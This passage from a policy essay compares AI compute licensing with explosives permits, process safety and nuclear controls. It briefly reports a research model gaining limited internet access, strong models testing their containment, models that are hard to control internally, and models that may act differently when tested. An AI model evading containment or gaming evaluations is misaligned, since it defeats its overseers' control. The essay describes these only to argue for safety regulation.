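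- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80% range of two- to fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast developers catch up with an existing capability, and gets 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how it averages the data.

If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a developer can match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today with:

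10<sup>26</sup> / g<sup>t</sup> FLOP

The last column of the table shows when 760 H100s, the licence threshold used earlier, could do in 59 days the work that now requires the whole example site.

| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 760 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 years |
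| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 years 4 months |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 year 10 months |

These projections could be badly wrong. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few data points. Ho acknowledges a criticism that one of his earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high because it assumed that all companies had equally good software. Some of the efficiency gains may also depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to two changes in how developers design and train language models. Ho notes that in one of its comparisons, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern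 holds for much larger models, owners of small clusters will benefit less than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so applying them to today's models requires a very large extrapolation.

A compute threshold looks more useful for delaying the spread of dangerous AI capabilities than for preventing it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the first model with a new and dangerous ability will probably come from a large company that needs a licence. Based on the figures in the table, owners of unlicensed clusters would follow two to six years later. Governments could use those years to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences, but they could not count on keeping the capability rare. Some researchers conclude that compute thresholds are a mistake. Ansari quotes Hooker's view that fixed ones are "shortsighted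 and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

### Training across many sites

Unlike an explosives magazine, a training run is tied to one location only as long as its chips have to be close together. Large companies already link their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a distributed run that would draw 10 gigawatts, about 160 times as much as the example site's servers. Only a very large company could assemble that much hardware, and a licence based on ownership would cover it wherever the data centres were.

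Runs that pool chips from many owners over the ordinary internet are harder to regulate. The developers of *Covenant-72B* describe theirs as the largest of its kind to date. Participants could join and leave freely, without anyone's approval, and together they trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

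6 × (72 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

That is about 0.5% of 10<sup>26</sup>. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a later run of a 100-billion-parameter model and calls it an early run. It reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, summarises research by Epoch AI which found that decentralised training runs over the internet were growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, but that the internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. At those rates, an internet run would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP around the end of 2027 and catch up with the frontier in about five years. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI considers a frontier-scale internet run technically feasible but doubts that organisers could gather enough chips this decade.

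Evaders would not need frontier-scale compute to get round a fixed threshold. At 65% of the speed assumed for the example site, about 12,300 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. Seventeen unrelated owners with up to 759 each could supply them, and none would need a licence. Ansari reports a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it is unrealistic because it would require controlling all distributed computing.

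This goes too far for runs of that size. A year's use of 12,300 H100s would be worth about $216 million at $2 per chip-hour, and people who contribute so much usually want payment or a share in the result. The law could therefore require the organiser of a run to get permission, whoever owned the chips. A network that has no organiser once it is running would be harder to regulate, because officials would have nobody to order to stop.

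### Learning from another model

Developers can save even more compute through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to Ho, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio applied to a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model, 760 H100s could train its student in under four months. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for larger models, but the example shows why a threshold applied to each model separately is easy to avoid. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, point out that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below it.

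A licence for chips would still cover that company, because training the teacher would take a large cluster. The law could also count the teacher's compute towards the student's. If another firm buys the teacher's answers and trains the student on them, the teacher's owner is in the same position as a precursor seller who receives an unusual order, and could have the same duty to report it. There is no such seller when the teacher is an open model that anyone can download.

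### Danger from the licence holder

The company that holds an AI compute licence may be a greater danger than outsiders who evade it. Explosives permits provide little guidance on this danger because ATF assumes, reasonably for a quarry, that a lawful owner knows what the explosives will do and wants to keep them from going off by accident.

Checks for theft and false declarations are less reliable safeguards for an AI developer than for an explosives or chemicals business. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Nobody had stolen a chip or lied about a customer. If the run had taken place at the example site, an inspector could have tested every accelerator, checked every employee and compared the declared use with the electricity bill without finding anything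 wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. It also reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

The incident was closer to a near miss than to a disaster, and the pause shows that a company can stop voluntarily. But the company itself decided when to stop and when the problem was solved. Leaving the example site idle for those 11 days would have lost about $26 million in rent. A developer more worried about its rivals than about its own model might have waited for better evidence before stopping.

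Later reports suggest that the problem is wider. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees' opinions don't measure risk, but these employees have seen models that outsiders have not. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A law that applied only at release would come too late for such a model, and one that only checked who owned the chips would not cover it.

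### Process safety as a precedent

Explosives factories have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies. In October 2025, an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, a lawful manufacturer in Tennessee, killed 16 people. Separate rules cover such accidents. Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 limited how much explosive and how many workers each factory building could hold, so that an explosion in one building would not set off the next or kill the whole workforce. US explosives manufacturers must follow the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 for work with highly hazardous chemicals.

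Under the OSHA standard, the company must write down what could go wrong at each step and how it will prevent it, and revise this analysis at least every five years. It must review new or substantially altered equipment before starting it up, and assess most changes to the process before making them. It must begin investigating any accident or serious near miss within 48 hours, and audit itself every three years. The EU's rules for major hazards go further and require operators of the most dangerous sites to submit a safety report. EU authorities must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

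| Rule for an explosives factory | Equivalent for a large training run | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards before work starts | Forecast what the model may be able to do and how it could cause harm | Poorly, because nobody can forecast new abilities reliably |
| Separate the buildings and limit what each one holds | Cut the training cluster off from the internet and restrict staff access | Fairly well, but a weakness in the software can defeat the separation |
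| Review safety before start-up | Review the model before training, before staff use it and before release | Well, if the reviewers can say no |
| Assess changes before making them | Repeat the review when the developer adds tools, data or much more compute | Well, though developers make changes every day |
| Investigate near misses within 48 hours | Investigate and report any escape from containment | Well, if the developer notices it |
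| Keep a means of emergency shutdown | Stop all jobs from a system that the model cannot reach | Fairly well, but a copied model may already have left |

OpenAI's new measures already resemble several of these rules. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Its 35-second shutdown would be fast for a factory, but a file the size of the Covenant model could be transferred out over a fast link in a third of that time, so the shutdown can only supplement the isolation.

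In her review of work on nuclear analogies, Hatz describes a small, fairly optimistic group of researchers who draw on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medicines. One of their proposals, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a preset limit. Another borrows from nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents and requires insurance. They also warn that AI models are hard to see into, that their safety goals may be ambiguous, and that companies control most of the information.

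The main objection to the process-safety precedent is that it depends on knowledge AI developers do not have. Engineers have detonated measured charges for more than a century, and can calculate how far a wall must stand from ten tonnes of explosive. No one can calculate how well isolated a model must be, and an escaped model could do harm at any distance. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which an explosive cannot do. Even in factories, it is hard to tell how many accidents the OSHA standard has prevented, and the standard did not list ammonium nitrate, so it did not cover the fertiliser that exploded in West, Texas.

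Even so, process safety is a better precedent than the explosives permit for regulating a developer's own training run. It assumes that even a competent, honest operator may have an accident, and it covers each stage of the work instead of ending when a licence is issued. The permit remains the better model for dealing with theft, front companies and illegal resale. In the US, ATF guards against criminals and OSHA against accidents. A compute regulator would need to borrow from both, because ATF's approach alone would cover physical security but not the training itself, and with OSHA's alone the regulator might not know that a data centre existed.

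An AI regulator would find it difficult to decide when to refuse approval, because it would have to judge whether the developer's evidence was too weak. A factory inspector can rely on a measurement, such as two buildings being ten metres too close. The law could reduce the AI regulator's discretion by making some failures automatic grounds for stopping a run, such as an unexplained internet connection or a shutdown system that failed its last test.

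### The case against non-proliferation models

Nobody disputes what a bomb does, but people who work on AI disagree about whether it could cause comparable harm. Some of the strongest critics of compute control think the first mistake is comparing AI with weapons at all. Most of them write about nuclear non-proliferation, but their argument applies to any regime that tries to keep a dangerous input away from certain users.

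AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons not to model AI governance on nuclear controls. The first is that AI is useful almost everywhere. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while most uses of AI will be commercial. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might having more physics graduates, and governments do not limit the number of physics degrees.

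Its second reason is that AI has no input as scarce and indispensable as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and the few companies that make them have only a temporary lead. Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to develop substitutes, so they delay its access to the technology rather than prevent it. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, a state has less need to acquire controlled chips.

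Finally, the strategic value of AI increases gradually. Even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, while an old AI model adds little. The article concedes that superintelligence might change this, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. It favors international standards like those for aviation and telecommunications, together with existing regulators for each use of AI.

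Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no clear line between peaceful and military work. A civilian nuclear plant can run without making bomb-grade material, but an AI system that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist find a poison. Private companies also lead the field. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine learning models, while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behaviour than technology, and they cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks.

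Much of this argument is weaker when the comparison is with explosives and chemical precursor controls rather than nuclear controls. Fertiliser is also useful almost everywhere, private companies make and sell it, and farmers and bombers can use the same product. Governments control it anyway, and accept that controls only make misuse harder. The evidence on whether chips can be controlled is mixed. Huawei's small share of world output suggests that the most advanced computing is still fairly easy to withhold, but smugglers have apparently taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, which supports the critics. Their point about substitutes is harder to answer because, unlike an explosive, a finished AI model can be downloaded.

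Vermeer's approach helps explain why both sides can be right. He thinks a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he looks to genetic engineering, where much of the governance has come from scientists' own norms. As compute requirements fall, a capability will move from the first group to the second, perhaps within a few years.

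### Rivalry between states

Delaying AI training might weaken a country, whereas making a quarry wait three months for an explosives permit does not. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest runs increases by about half in 90 days, the time ATF has to decide on an explosives application. Developers and some officials will therefore argue that a strict licence helps China, and Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

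An international agreement would remove that objection, but the precedents are discouraging. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Chip controls have the same difficulty. Ansari warns that chip-importing countries will resist any system that lets the United States switch off their chips remotely, and cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation.

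A country can license AI compute without other countries' agreement, and doing so could protect it from accidents at its own companies whatever its rivals do. An AI system that escaped from a data centre in Texas would endanger Texas first. This argument is strongest for safety rules that cause little delay, such as isolating the cluster and investigating near misses, and weakest for a long halt that only one country observes.

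Rivals can also cooperate on safety without trusting each other much. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code. Klyman and Piliero want an AI equivalent. They also suggest adapting the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which each side gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments would instead tell each other about serious AI incidents and the start of large training runs. A government that kept no record of large training runs on its territory would have little to report.
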